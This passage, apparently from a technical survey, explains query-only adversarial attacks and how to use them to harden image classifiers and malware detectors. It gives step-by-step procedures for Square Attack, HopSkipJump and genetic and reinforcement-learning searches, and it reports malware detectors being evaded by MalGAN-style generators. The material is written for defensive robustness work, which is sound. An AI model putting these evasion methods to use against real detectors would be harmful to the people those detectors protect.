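With 1,000 queries, the attacker can take ten steps using 50 random directions each. Each step moves 55% of the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss and 45% in the opposite direction, so on a locally linear loss it gains about a tenth as much as a white-box step of the same size. A single random direction has a cosine of only 0.018 with the true gradient, and the estimate from 50 directions is about seven times better aligned.

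Random directions are a poor way to get an accurate gradient. Plain finite differences give an almost exact one with 3,073 queries, while NES with 2,000 queries reaches a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the true gradient. The random directions overlap, so later ones partly repeat earlier measurements. Using n perpendicular directions would raise the cosine to about √(n/d), which is 0.57 for 1,000 directions and 1 when n reaches d. NES's two-sided differences also use two queries per direction. An attacker who queries only x + σu and subtracts a shared baseline can try 100 directions with 100 queries instead of 50, which raises the cosine from 0.13 to 0.18. However, the curvature of the loss no longer cancels out.

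If gradient masking makes the true gradient misleading, an accurate estimate of it is also misleading. A larger σ can help, because NES estimates the slope of the loss averaged over a random neighbourhood of x, and averaging over a wider neighbourhood smooths out small bumps. A trainer who already has the true gradient gains little from estimating it with a small σ. Estimation is more useful when a model returns scores but has no usable gradient.

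### Random search with squares

Random search does without slopes altogether. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change if it makes the prediction worse. The method dates from 1963, and its efficiency depends almost entirely on what changes the attacker proposes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found proposals that suit image classifiers. Under a maximum-norm limit ε, their attack works like this:

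1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε and give every pixel in the square that shift from its original value, clipped to the valid range.
3. Query the model and compute the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Keep the new square if this margin has shrunk, and otherwise restore the old pixels.
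4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares, and stop when the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The margin avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and actual error that Robey and colleagues described. It always uses the incorrect class with the highest current score, so the attacker doesn't need a separate search for each class.

The size of the squares follows a fixed schedule. An attacker allowed 10,000 queries halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times after that. In an image 224 pixels wide, squares that start at 5% of the image's area shrink from 50 pixels across to 3. The attacker uses large squares first to find a rough harmful pattern quickly, then refines it with smaller ones.

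Squares work well because convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers, scan an image with small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete filter windows, so it can strongly affect more of the network's first layer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with an undefended ResNet-50 network. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, but only 73 when it changed squares with a single shift per channel. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

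On the same network, a gradient estimator called Bandits, which exploits correlations in the gradient, took 727 queries on average, ten times as many as Square Attack. On another undefended network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, because its opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded. These averages cover only successful attacks, but Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images on the three networks at ε = 0.05.

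The theory behind the attack is weaker than its experimental results. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant with an independent sign for each pixel approaches a point where the gradient is zero, if the loss is smooth and the size of the change is unlimited. The proof doesn't cover the faster version with one sign per channel, and a point with zero gradient need not be the worst one in the perturbation set.

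Random search is the natural choice on images for a trainer with access to scores, especially if the gradients may be misleading. But its proposals always use the full ε, except where pixel values are clipped at the ends of the brightness range. Training only on Square Attack's output could therefore leave the model vulnerable to smaller changes, like the network Teymourian and colleagues examined. A trainer can check for this by testing the model at smaller values of ε.

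### Following the boundary with labels alone

Small moves are informative to a label-only attacker only at the decision boundary, where they can flip the label and the pattern of flips shows which way the boundary faces. An early method, Boundary Attack, wandered along the boundary at random and discarded every proposal that the model classified correctly. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) faults such early attacks for neglecting the information in past queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the failed proposals too:

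1. Blend the original image with random noise, in growing proportion, until the model misclassifies it.
2. Search the line between this image and the original by repeated halving, until the misclassified point lies almost on the boundary.
3. Try many tiny random moves from there. Add up the directions that leave the image misclassified and subtract those that restore the correct label. The sum points away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
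4. Move along this direction. On round t, start with a step of 1/√t times the current distance from the original, and halve it until the new point is misclassified.
5. Return to step 2, with more random moves than before. Chen and colleagues use 100√t on round t.

Moving deeper into the misclassified region helps because the line back to the original usually crosses the boundary at a point closer to the original. Progress stops when this line meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the nearest boundary point. Chen and colleagues proved that the method converges to such a point if there are two classes, the boundary is smooth and the attacker knows the exact direction. That point may be the closest only among nearby boundary points.

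A label gives only the sign of g·u, not its size. If the starting point lies exactly on the boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, repeating the accuracy calculation with signs gives a cosine of about √(n/(n − 1 + πd/2)). For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 labels give a cosine of 0.14. The same number of score queries gives 0.13 with two-sided differences and 0.18 with one-sided ones, so labels are nearly as informative as scores at the boundary.

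Label-only attacks use many queries because they start from a heavily altered image and shrink the change over many rounds. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean distance, the binary search between the original and altered images takes about 18 queries per round, and the random moves take 838 queries in total over the first five rounds, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

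Chen and colleagues tested a maximum-norm version of HopSkipJump on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The median change was 0.023 (about 6/255) after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.127 for Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump's median fell to 0.008 after 5,000 queries and 0.005 after 20,000. After 1,000 queries, about 70% of its examples were within the usual limit of 8/255. A trainer using this limit would not yet have a valid adversarial example for the other 30%.

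A label-only search usually ends close to the boundary, where the loss may be well below the highest in the set. A trainer can partly make up for this by then scaling the change up to the full limit. In the two-feature example, the nearest boundary point was (0.233, 0.467), and scaling its change from one sixth to 0.2 gives (0.2, 0.5), the input with the highest loss in the square. In a neural network, the scaled input may land in a region where the answer is right again, so it is worth checking with one more query.

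A trainer who can read the scores has little reason to use a label-only search for the whole training set. Label-only search is more useful when the system returns only labels, or when its scores are too coarse or noisy to show small improvements.

### Choosing among permitted edits

An attacker can't move a sentence or a program slightly in a random direction, but can still compare complete sets of edits. A genetic algorithm does this with a population of candidates that it recombines over many generations. Alzantot and colleagues applied one to images. Their attack needed 237 times fewer queries than a coordinate-by-coordinate gradient estimator on an ImageNet network, and more than 2,000 times fewer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each candidate was an altered image. If each candidate is instead a list of permitted edits, the steps carry over as follows:

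1. **Start.** Create a population of random edit lists, apply each to the original, and check that the result meets the limits.
2. **Score.** Query the model on every candidate. The fitness is high when the correct class has a low score compared with its rivals.
3. **Select.** Keep the best candidate unchanged. Draw pairs of parents at random, with better candidates more likely to be chosen.
4. **Cross.** Build each child by taking some edits from one parent and some from the other.
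5. **Mutate.** Occasionally add, drop or replace an edit at random. If the child breaks a limit, repair it or discard it before spending a query.
6. **Repeat** until a candidate causes an error or the queries run out.

The twenty-word sentence from the previous section has ten synonyms per word and allows at most three replacements. An attacker that uses a population of 20 over 50 generations makes at most 1,000 queries, which cover less than 0.1% of the permitted versions. If one parent replaces the third and seventh words and another replaces the twelfth, a child can combine the changes to the third and twelfth words even if the attacker has never tried that pair.

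A simpler greedy search would test each possible replacement on its own, keep the best, and repeat. Three rounds take 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries. The search will miss two edits that are harmless separately but cause an error together, unless it happens to keep one of them for another reason. A genetic algorithm is more likely to find such pairs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

If the attacker sees only labels, all candidates that the model still classifies correctly have the same fitness, so the search is random until it finds a first error. After that, the attacker can rank the successful candidates by their number of edits. This is a further reason to give the training attack access to scores when hardening malware and text classifiers.

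A genetic algorithm starts its search over for each new input. With reinforcement learning, the attacker instead trains a policy, a program that takes the current input and chooses the next edit. The policy receives a reward when an edit lowers the correct class's score or causes an error, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. After training on many inputs, the policy can often attack a new one with few queries. McFadden and colleagues' program did this against malware detectors similar to those it had been trained against.

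Gradient estimation is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proved that the one-sided estimator with normally distributed directions is identical to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, applied to a problem where the only decision is which random change to try and the loss determines the reward. With NES, the attacker fits such a policy to a single input and then discards it, whereas training one policy on many inputs spreads the work of training across them.

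How many queries this saves depends on how quickly the target model changes. Suppose training a policy takes 5 million queries, and using it takes 20 per input. For 50,000 inputs the total is 6 million, or 120 per input instead of 1,000. But adversarial training keeps updating the model, and a policy that exploited its old weaknesses may stop working. If the trainer has to train the policy from scratch ten times during one pass over the data, the total rises to 1,020 queries per input, and the policy no longer saves any. Continuing to train the old policy should take fewer queries than starting again, so the method suits slow changes to the model and families of inputs that share weaknesses.

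Another option is to learn only how to search. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced Square Attack's fixed schedule with small neural networks that choose the size and colour of each square based on the share of the query budget used and the success rate of recent proposals. They trained these controllers with white-box gradients on one CIFAR-10 network, then used them without gradients on others. The learned controllers found more errors than the hand-made schedules, including on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Because they respond to success rates and not to the details of one model, they may also stay effective longer than a policy that has memorised particular edits.

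Reinforcement learning can also guide the search on a single image. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) treats each change to the image as a decision and adapts soft actor-critic, a method that can learn from old decisions as well as new ones. The attack needed significantly fewer queries than Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. On one ImageNet network, its advantage was on the images hardest to attack. It can also send queries for one image in batches. NES can likewise evaluate all the directions of a step together, and HopSkipJump sends most of its queries in batches, although the paper calls this property unique.

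### The cost of one pass over the training data

Ten NES steps with 50 two-sided directions per step take 10 × 50 × 2 = 1,000 forward passes per image, or 50 million per epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ten PGD steps take ten forward and ten backward passes per image. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, PGD needs the equivalent of about 30 forward passes per image, or 1.5 million per epoch.

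The weight update adds about three units of work per image in both cases. Training with NES therefore takes roughly 1,003 units per image, 30 times as much as the 33 for PGD. PGD's steps follow the exact gradient, while NES's follow an estimate that has a cosine of 0.13 with it. If NES were limited to the same amount of work as PGD, it could sample only about one direction per step, and the cosine would fall to 0.018. The difference in running time may be somewhat smaller than a factor of 30, because forward passes alone need less memory and so allow larger batches.

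**Early stopping** is the simplest way to save queries. Square Attack stops at the first error, and on the undefended ResNet-50 it used an average of 73 queries out of a limit of 10,000. Early stopping saves less as training makes the network more robust. If the limit is 1,000, half the images resist the attack and the others still take 73 queries on average, the overall average is 537, and most queries go to searches that find no error. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked adversarially trained MNIST networks, they allowed 20,000 queries and 50 restarts per image. Stopping at the first error also gives an input just past the decision boundary, where the loss may be well below its maximum. A trainer can continue the search for a fixed number of queries after the first error, but this uses some of the queries saved.

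**Warm starts** avoid repeating the early steps of each search. A trainer can store the alteration found for an image, try it first on the next pass, and check with one query whether it still works. Many trainers randomly shift and mirror their images on each pass, so they have to apply the same shift and mirroring to the stored alteration. If the old starting point always leads to the same weakness, occasional fresh starts help find others.

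DACES, a label-only attack from Duwe, Münz and Hoos's *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, uses a different kind of warm start. It is built on an evolutionary algorithm that draws a population of changes to the image from a normal distribution, ranks them by size with a heavy penalty for those that cause no error, and fits the next distribution to the best ones. The search starts at the original image and widens the distribution until one sample causes an error, instead of starting from a large change and shrinking it.

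DACES also saves queries by not always checking every candidate. While the population is far from the boundary, DACES queries only the candidate with the smallest alteration. Once that candidate fails to cause an error, DACES queries about 30% of the population, and near the boundary it queries every candidate. This allowed 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

**Searching in fewer dimensions** helps every method whose accuracy depends on d. For ImageNet, one version of DACES searches a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells with three colours, which has 768 numbers instead of the full image's 150,528, and copies each cell's value to the surrounding pixels. With 50 directions, an NES estimate in the full space would have a cosine of only 0.018 with the true gradient. On the grid, the estimate would have a cosine of 0.25 with the part of the gradient that the grid can express. Its cosine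 with the whole gradient is 0.25 times the share of the gradient's length that lies in the grid, so searching the grid gives a better estimate if that share is above about 7%. A randomly chosen set of 768 dimensions would capture about 7%, and a coarse grid should capture more because image classifiers respond strongly to uniform patches.

The same restriction can harm training, because a search that produces only coarse patterns does not train the model to resist fine ones. Similarly, the malware detectors trained on half of the permitted code fragments remained vulnerable to attacks using the rest. A trainer can start the search on the grid and then refine the result at full resolution, or vary the grid between passes.

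**Reusing queries** makes each step more accurate without extra queries. Qiu, Xie and colleagues kept the losses from the last few steps and averaged them with the new ones. They also subtracted the average recent loss as a baseline, instead of the loss at the current point. In an attack on an MNIST network, the number of steps fell from 2,330 to 856 with one update rule and from 6,530 to 1,100 with another. The new baseline alone reduced the counts to 1,240 and 3,260.

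Qiu, Hong and colleagues also estimated the loss's curvature from the same queries. In their MNIST test, the basic method took 1,629 steps, the 2025 method took 538 and the new one took 403. Even 403 steps is about 40 times as many as the ten in the training example.

The old losses measure the slope at earlier points. Averaging over the last four steps, with 50 directions each, would raise the cosine for a CIFAR-10 image from 0.13 to 0.25, but only if the gradient had stayed the same. Qiu, Xie and colleagues showed that reusing old losses gives an estimate of the average of the past gradients, and that the resulting error can grow with the step size and the number of steps kept. A training attack with only ten steps has to take large steps, so it will probably gain less from reuse than the long MNIST attacks did.

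Attacks that use the same number of queries can also differ in running time. Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries per image and timed them on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. On ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds and the next fastest attack took 75. On CIFAR-100, which has small images, the two took almost the same time, 23.6 and 23.8 seconds. HopSkipJump ran on an ordinary processor because its code did not transfer easily, but it still needed the fewest queries to reach small changes on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks.

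At 23.6 seconds per image, one pass over 50,000 training images would take almost two weeks on that processor. A trainer would have to use far fewer queries, attack many images together, or run the label-only search on only a small part of the data.

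## Running the training loop

The searches described so far attack a model with fixed weights. In adversarial training the weights keep changing, so the trainer has to decide how often to rerun the attack. Attacking every batch just before the model trains on it keeps the examples current but takes the most queries. The trainer can instead work in rounds, running a long attack on the current model and then retraining it on everything found so far.

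### Fresh examples for every batch

```
start with weights θ
for each pass over the training data:
    for each batch of inputs x with correct labels y:
        for each x in the batch:
            x' ← result of a query-only search around x at the current θ
        loss ← average loss on the altered inputs x' with labels y
               (plus clean inputs, if the trainer mixes them in)
        θ ← θ − step size × gradient of the loss in θ
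        discard the altered inputs
```

The attacker must run a new search for every input on every pass through the training data. At 1,000 queries per image, 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 5 billion queries.

This schedule suits models that run quickly and searches that start afresh on each input, such as Square Attack. It also requires a model that learns in small steps, as neural networks do. Learned attack policies need a model that changes more slowly.

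### Rounds and a growing pool

```
train the model on clean data
pool ← empty
for each round:
    train or reset the attacker, then run it against the current model
    finds ← altered inputs that the current model gets wrong
    new ← finds, minus duplicates and inputs already in the pool
    if new is empty, even with more attack effort: stop
    add new to the pool, each with its correct label
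    retrain the model on the clean data and the pool
    check accuracy on clean data and on every earlier round's finds
```

Attacking the same 50,000 images in fifteen rounds takes 750 million queries, 15% of the earlier figure. However, the examples go out of date between rounds. The model may train on the same stored alterations for many passes, while other weaknesses go undetected until the next attack.

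The model stays fixed during each attack, which gives a learned attack policy time to train. The trainer also needs only a larger training set, not a special training algorithm, so the approach can be used with models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and can't be updated with small gradient steps.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, gave an early general version of this loop for spam filters and other detectors. They proved that if the loop stops because the attacker has nothing new to add, the total loss on the clean data and the pool is at least as large as the loss under attack on the training data. The bound holds because the pool already contains the example the attacker would produce from each malicious input, and the other examples can only add to the total, since losses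 are never negative. Training has therefore lowered an upper bound on the loss under attack, whereas a weak search alone gives only a lower bound.

The bound covers only the attacker used in the loop. Li and colleagues point out that real attackers may find better alterations than an approximate search does. They extended the bound to a search with random restarts, adding a margin for the chance that the search misses the best alteration. In their experiments, the loop usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

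### Retraining once on a fixed set

A trainer can also attack the model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training data, retrain and stop. The retrained model usually handles those examples correctly, but the trainer hasn't tested it against a new attack.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, tested what happens when the attacker responds. Their attack, MalGAN, trains one neural network to imitate the detector's labels and another to add features to malware until the first network classifies it as harmless. Each of the 160 features records whether a program calls a particular system function, and the attack may add any number of them.

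After retraining on MalGAN's examples, the random forest detector caught 100% of them. Hu and Tan then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection fell to 0% after one pass over the attacker's data. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same result each time.

Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, repeated the test with five kinds of detector and three attackers. The attackers were MalGAN, Mal-LSGAN (a MalGAN variant with a different loss) and their own Mal-D2GAN, which adds a second detector for the attacker to train against. Every retrained detector caught 100% of the stored examples. The table gives the percentage caught after the attacker had retrained too.

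| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17.0 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Decision tree | 36.9 | 20.1 | 0.9 |
| AdaBoost | 20.7 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 43.6 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.3 | 11.1 | 14.7 |

One round of retraining seemed to solve the problem for a random forest tested against Mal-LSGAN, but the same procedure against Mal-D2GAN left a detector that missed almost everything. A vendor who tested only against Mal-LSGAN would therefore be misled. MalGAN did worse in Hoang and colleagues' tests than in Hu and Tan's 2017 tests, perhaps partly because Hoang and colleagues trained the attackers for 20 passes, whereas Hu and Tan allowed up to 100.

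Hu and Tan's ten alternations also show that repeating the cycle doesn't guarantee progress. A single generator supplied each round's examples and could add features without limit, so the detector may have learned one narrow pattern at a time. The two longer loops described next used more varied examples, and their attackers became less successful over the rounds.

### AutoRobust and REPLICANT

AutoRobust is the training method from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' antivirus study, in which the detector classifies programs using reports of what they did while running. They started with a detector that was about 99% accurate on unaltered reports. In each round, a reinforcement-learning attacker edited malware reports until the detector classified them as harmless or the edits reached the limit. All the edited reports, including those that reached the limit without evading detection, went into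 the pool with their original labels. The detector then trained for one pass on a mixture of clean and edited reports, and the next round began with a new attacker. The full run had 15 rounds.

Editing the reports directly made this practical. With real programs, the trainer would have to rebuild the malware after each edit and run it for 150 seconds to get a new report. With 50,000 edits per round, running the programs alone would take 50,000 × 15 × 150 seconds, or 31,250 hours. With 200,000 edits, it would take 125,000 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that an average run would take about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours when they edited the reports.

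The shortcut is valid only if each edited report could come from a working program, so the attacker had to follow the editing rules described earlier. To check the edits, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the software that monitors running programs to make the same changes during execution, and inspected a handful of runs by hand. This is modest evidence for a method that makes many thousands of edits. However, the defender needs only realistic reports, not the working programs that a real attacker has to deliver.

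McFadden and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with REPLICANT and worked on features, since they knew in advance which features each code fragment would add. They trained a new attacker in each round and kept every distinct example that evaded the detector during this training, including early ones, when the attacker was still trying moves almost at random. A fully trained attacker tends to repeat the same edits, so collecting examples throughout training gave the detector many more variants of each malicious app.

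### Choosing the starting model and the mixture

Both loops began with a trained detector. An untrained model makes errors on unaltered inputs, so attacking it wastes queries. Starting from a trained model also shortens the stage that needs the most queries. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers for 100 passes against an initial attack, then for 10 passes when they introduced a new one. At 1,000 queries per image, 10 passes over CIFAR-10 would take 500 million queries, and 100 passes would take 5 billion. If gradients are available, the trainer can use PGD examples, which are faster to generate, for the long first stage and save the queries for the second.

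The next choice is the ratio of clean to adversarial inputs. Too few adversarial examples have little effect on the model, while too many reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In malware detection, only the malicious class has adversarial examples, so adding more of them also makes malware more common in the training data than it is in practice, which can lead to false alarms.

In a version of AutoRobust that classified malware by family, the attack success rate moved erratically in some rounds while accuracy on clean reports dropped. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to this ratio and to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. The problem became much less prominent when they adjusted the ratio. Published loops don't establish a single best value, so a trainer has to try several and compare the results on clean data and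 under a fresh attack.

Deleting old examples can control the ratio, but Li and colleagues warn that it voids their bound, because a deleted example may be the one the attacker would choose against the final model. Reweighting the pool to restore the original class balance also voids the bound. Keeping the whole pool and drawing a fixed share of each batch from it is a form of reweighting, so the bound doesn't hold there either. But this method keeps every example available, and losing the guarantee matters little in most real projects because the proof assumes a near-perfect attacker.

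### Duplicates and the number of starting points

Different edits can produce the same features. For instance, adding two code fragments in either order gives a detector the same list of zeros and ones. Without a check for duplicates, an easy trick that the attacker finds thousands of times would dominate the pool. The check should compare the model's input features, since two programs with identical features are the same training example.

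Li and colleagues also grouped similar malicious inputs, which led to fewer rounds and fewer additions per round. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) altered only 40 of about 4,300 malicious Android apps in the training data, to imitate a defender who has few samples of a new attack. In one test, the attack disguised the permissions that apps request. The detector caught 42% of 100 other malicious apps altered this way before retraining and 88% afterwards.

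Forty starting points were enough there because the attack altered every app in the same way. If the attack found a different weakness in each app, forty would probably leave many weaknesses unfixed. Retraining can also fail to improve detection. When Berger and colleagues used an attack that encrypts text inside the app, a neural-network detector caught 84% of altered malware before and after retraining. The attack encrypts the text in the same way regardless of the detector's output, so another round would have produced the same apps.

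### How hard to attack, and when to stop

As the model improves, an attacker with a fixed budget finds fewer errors. McFadden and colleagues measured this on seven detectors, using the same number of attacker updates in every round. The loop added 15,776 new examples in the first round, 1,930 in the fifth and 134 in the tenth. A trainer watching only these numbers might have stopped after the tenth round.

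They then doubled the attacker's updates after every five rounds.

| Round | New examples, fixed effort | New examples, doubled every five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,776 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1,717 |
| 6 | 865 | 1,998 |
| 10 | 134 | 541 |
| 11 | 88 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 82 | 221 |

The first doubling only halted the decline for a round, but the second raised the count from 541 to 3,444. Over the last ten rounds, the growing schedule found 12,289 new examples and the fixed one 2,091. The growing schedule's attackers trained three times as long in those rounds, so they found about twice as many per update. These counts don't measure robustness directly, but they show that the detectors still had thousands of weaknesses when the weaker attacker had almost stopped finding any.

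An old attacker can also make the detector seem more robust than it is. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues started each round with a new attacker because attackers from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, even though new ones could still beat it. Accuracy on stored examples is also a poor guide. In AutoRobust, it stayed near 100% even in early rounds, when new attackers often succeeded, because the test examples came from the same attacker as the training examples.

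Li and colleagues stop when the attacker finds nothing new. Berger and colleagues also set a maximum number of rounds, and they warn that too many rounds can overfit the model to one attack and harm its performance on clean data. A sensible way to combine these is to start a new attacker with twice the effort when the current one finds little, and to stop only if the new one also finds little. If accuracy on clean data falls below an agreed level before then, the trainer should adjust the mixture of training data or return to an earlier version of the model.

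### An illustrative ledger

The numbers in this example are invented. A trainer has 9,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps. In each round, the attacker tries to disguise every malicious app, using at most 500 queries per app. Successful attempts take an average of 100 queries in the first round, 200 in the second and 300 in the third, while failed attempts use all 500.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
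|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that evade the detector | 900 | 400 | 150 |
| Queries used | 140,000 | 380,000 | 470,000 |
| Duplicates removed | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| New examples added | 840 | 360 | 120 |
| Size of the pool | 840 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Queries per new example | 167 | 1,056 | 3,917 |
| Stored examples that evade after retraining | 0 | 84 | 6 |
| Harmless apps flagged after retraining | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

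In the second round, the trainer fills the adversarial part of each batch mostly with the newest examples. The detector learns to catch those but forgets some from the first round, and 84 stored examples evade it again. In the third round, 20 of the 30 duplicates are examples already in the pool, which means the attacker has rediscovered forgotten weaknesses. The trainer now draws evenly from the whole pool and reduces the adversarial share of each batch. Only 6 stored examples still evade the detector, and false alarms fall too.

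If the trainer had simply added the pool to the clean data, malware would have risen from 10% of the training set to 20.5% by the end.

Each new example takes 23 times as many queries in the third round as in the first, mostly because failed searches use the full 500. The third round's 15% evasion rate was measured before the last retraining, so the final detector needs to be attacked too. Suppose the trainer raises the limit to 1,000 queries per app for that attack. Stopping is reasonable if the attacker finds 20 new examples, but if it finds 300, the number of new examples per round had been falling because of the query limit.

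### Forgetting and cycling

Checking the whole pool after each retraining takes one query per stored example (1,320 in the ledger) and reveals forgetting early. Forgetting is most likely when the trainer changes the type of attack. Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image classifier only on a new attack weakened its robustness to earlier ones. They used gradients to make their examples, but the weight updates work the same way with examples made from queries.

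The obvious remedy is to keep using the old attacks. Dai and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first method runs every known attack on every image and trains on the worst result, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of attacks. The second picks one attack per batch, with a probability proportional to the model's recent loss under that attack. If the recent losses under three attacks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trainer uses them for 60%, 30% and 10% of batches. A query-only trainer makes far fewer queries with the second method.

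They also added a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's raw scores on an image and on its altered version. Using this penalty during fine-tuning raised the share of images the model classified correctly under every attack by up to 7.85 percentage points.

Cycling is a more persistent form of forgetting, in which fixing one weakness brings back an earlier one. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it can happen even to a linear classifier with a perfect attacker. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.2.

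1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since high values indicate the positive class.
2. The attacker lowers it by 0.2 in the positive class and raises it by 0.2 in the negative class. The averages are now −0.1 and +0.1.
3. A classifier trained only on these examples gives the feature a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses the shifts, which moves the averages to +0.3 and −0.3. The next classifier returns to a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

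The solution is to give the feature no weight, because the attacker can always reverse its meaning. Balcan and colleagues showed that the game between attacker and classifier has an equilibrium in which the classifier does this, but that training only on the latest examples may never reach it.

Keeping examples from every round in a pool reduces the swings. If the trainer keeps the original data and adds an equal number of first-round examples, the feature averages zero in both classes, and a classifier that uses only this feature gives it zero weight. With other proportions, the weight may still change sign for a while, but the swings shrink as each new round becomes a smaller part of the pool. Training on fresh examples for every batch loses this effect because earlier examples aren't kept. Small weight updates make the swings smaller in that case, but they don't rule out cycling.

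Cycling shows up as new attackers succeeding at about the same rate each round, while the model catches nearly everything from the round before. If examples from two rounds ago then start working again, the model has gone back to an earlier weakness. In Hu and Tan's ten alternations, detection swung between 100% and 0%, which fits the first of these patterns.

### Updates after deployment

Hardening can also wear off after the loop has ended. Harmless and malicious software both change, so a detector needs regular training on new apps, and these updates contain no adversarial examples. In the earlier example of a detector that adds up feature weights, adversarial training raised the weight of a harmless component from −1 to −0.5, so an attacker gained less by adding it. New harmless apps contain that component too, and training on them pushes the weight back down.

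McFadden and colleagues followed this process over three years of Android apps. Each month they updated the detectors with the 400 apps the detectors were least certain about. In one version they also ran a round of REPLICANT on the newly collected malware and added the examples it found to the update. The table shows how often an attacker with access to confidence scores succeeded and the detectors' F1 score on unaltered apps, both averaged over time. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

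| Detector | Attack success rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened, ordinary updates | 98.2% | 49.8 |
| Hardened, no updates | 0.1% | 29.5 |
| Hardened, ordinary updates | 19.4% | 47.9 |
| Hardened, updates with new adversarial examples | 0.6% | 49.0 |

Without updates, the hardened detector stayed robust but became poor at ordinary detection. Ordinary updates restored most of its accuracy but let the attacker succeed in almost a fifth of cases. Adding new adversarial examples to each update prevented nearly all of this loss of robustness, without making the detector less accurate than ordinary updates did. Results were similar for an attacker who saw only labels, with success rates of 0.4% without updates, 20.6% with ordinary updates and 0.8% with updates that included adversarial examples.

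These attackers had finished training before the three years began and never adapted to the updated detectors. Newly trained attackers did better, with the 9.9% success rate given earlier, even against hardened detectors that had received no later updates. The 0.6% rate therefore shows that the updates preserved the detectors' resistance to old attackers. A malware author who retrains would probably succeed more often.

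## Hardening a model that offers no gradients

A model can lack gradients in different senses. A random forest has none, but its owner can refit it in minutes. A neural network behind a company's interface does have gradients, but an outside defender can't see them or change the weights. A system that runs a physics simulator may have weights the trainer can set freely, but the trainer can't compute how the loss depends on them. These situations need different methods, which use anywhere from zero to tens of billions of queries.

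### Trees that the trainer can refit

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, while boosting trains trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. In all three, the output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. A small change to the input usually crosses no threshold, so an attacker who uses finite differences measures a slope of zero.

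Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a phishing detector built with XGBoost, a boosting program. They averaged its accuracy over alterations from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, an attack that uses finite differences, the average was 0.98, almost the same as the accuracy on unaltered inputs. Under Square Attack, it was 0.36 with 150 queries per input, compared with 980 for ZOO. In a separate test, raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 didn't lower the detector's accuracy. A trainer who relied on ZOO would have found almost no adversarial examples to train on and might have concluded that the detector was already robust.

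With a suitable attack, the trainer can refit the trees in rounds, as described earlier. A single added example can change a tree abruptly. Suppose six harmless apps show a privacy notice and four malicious apps don't. All four malicious apps read the user's contacts, and so does one harmless app. The tree-growing program scores the two groups that each possible first split would create, and chooses the split with the lowest total. A group of m malicious and h harmless apps scores 2mh/(m + h), which is zero if the group is pure. Splitting on the notice scores 0 and splitting on contacts scores 1.6, so the program splits on the notice.

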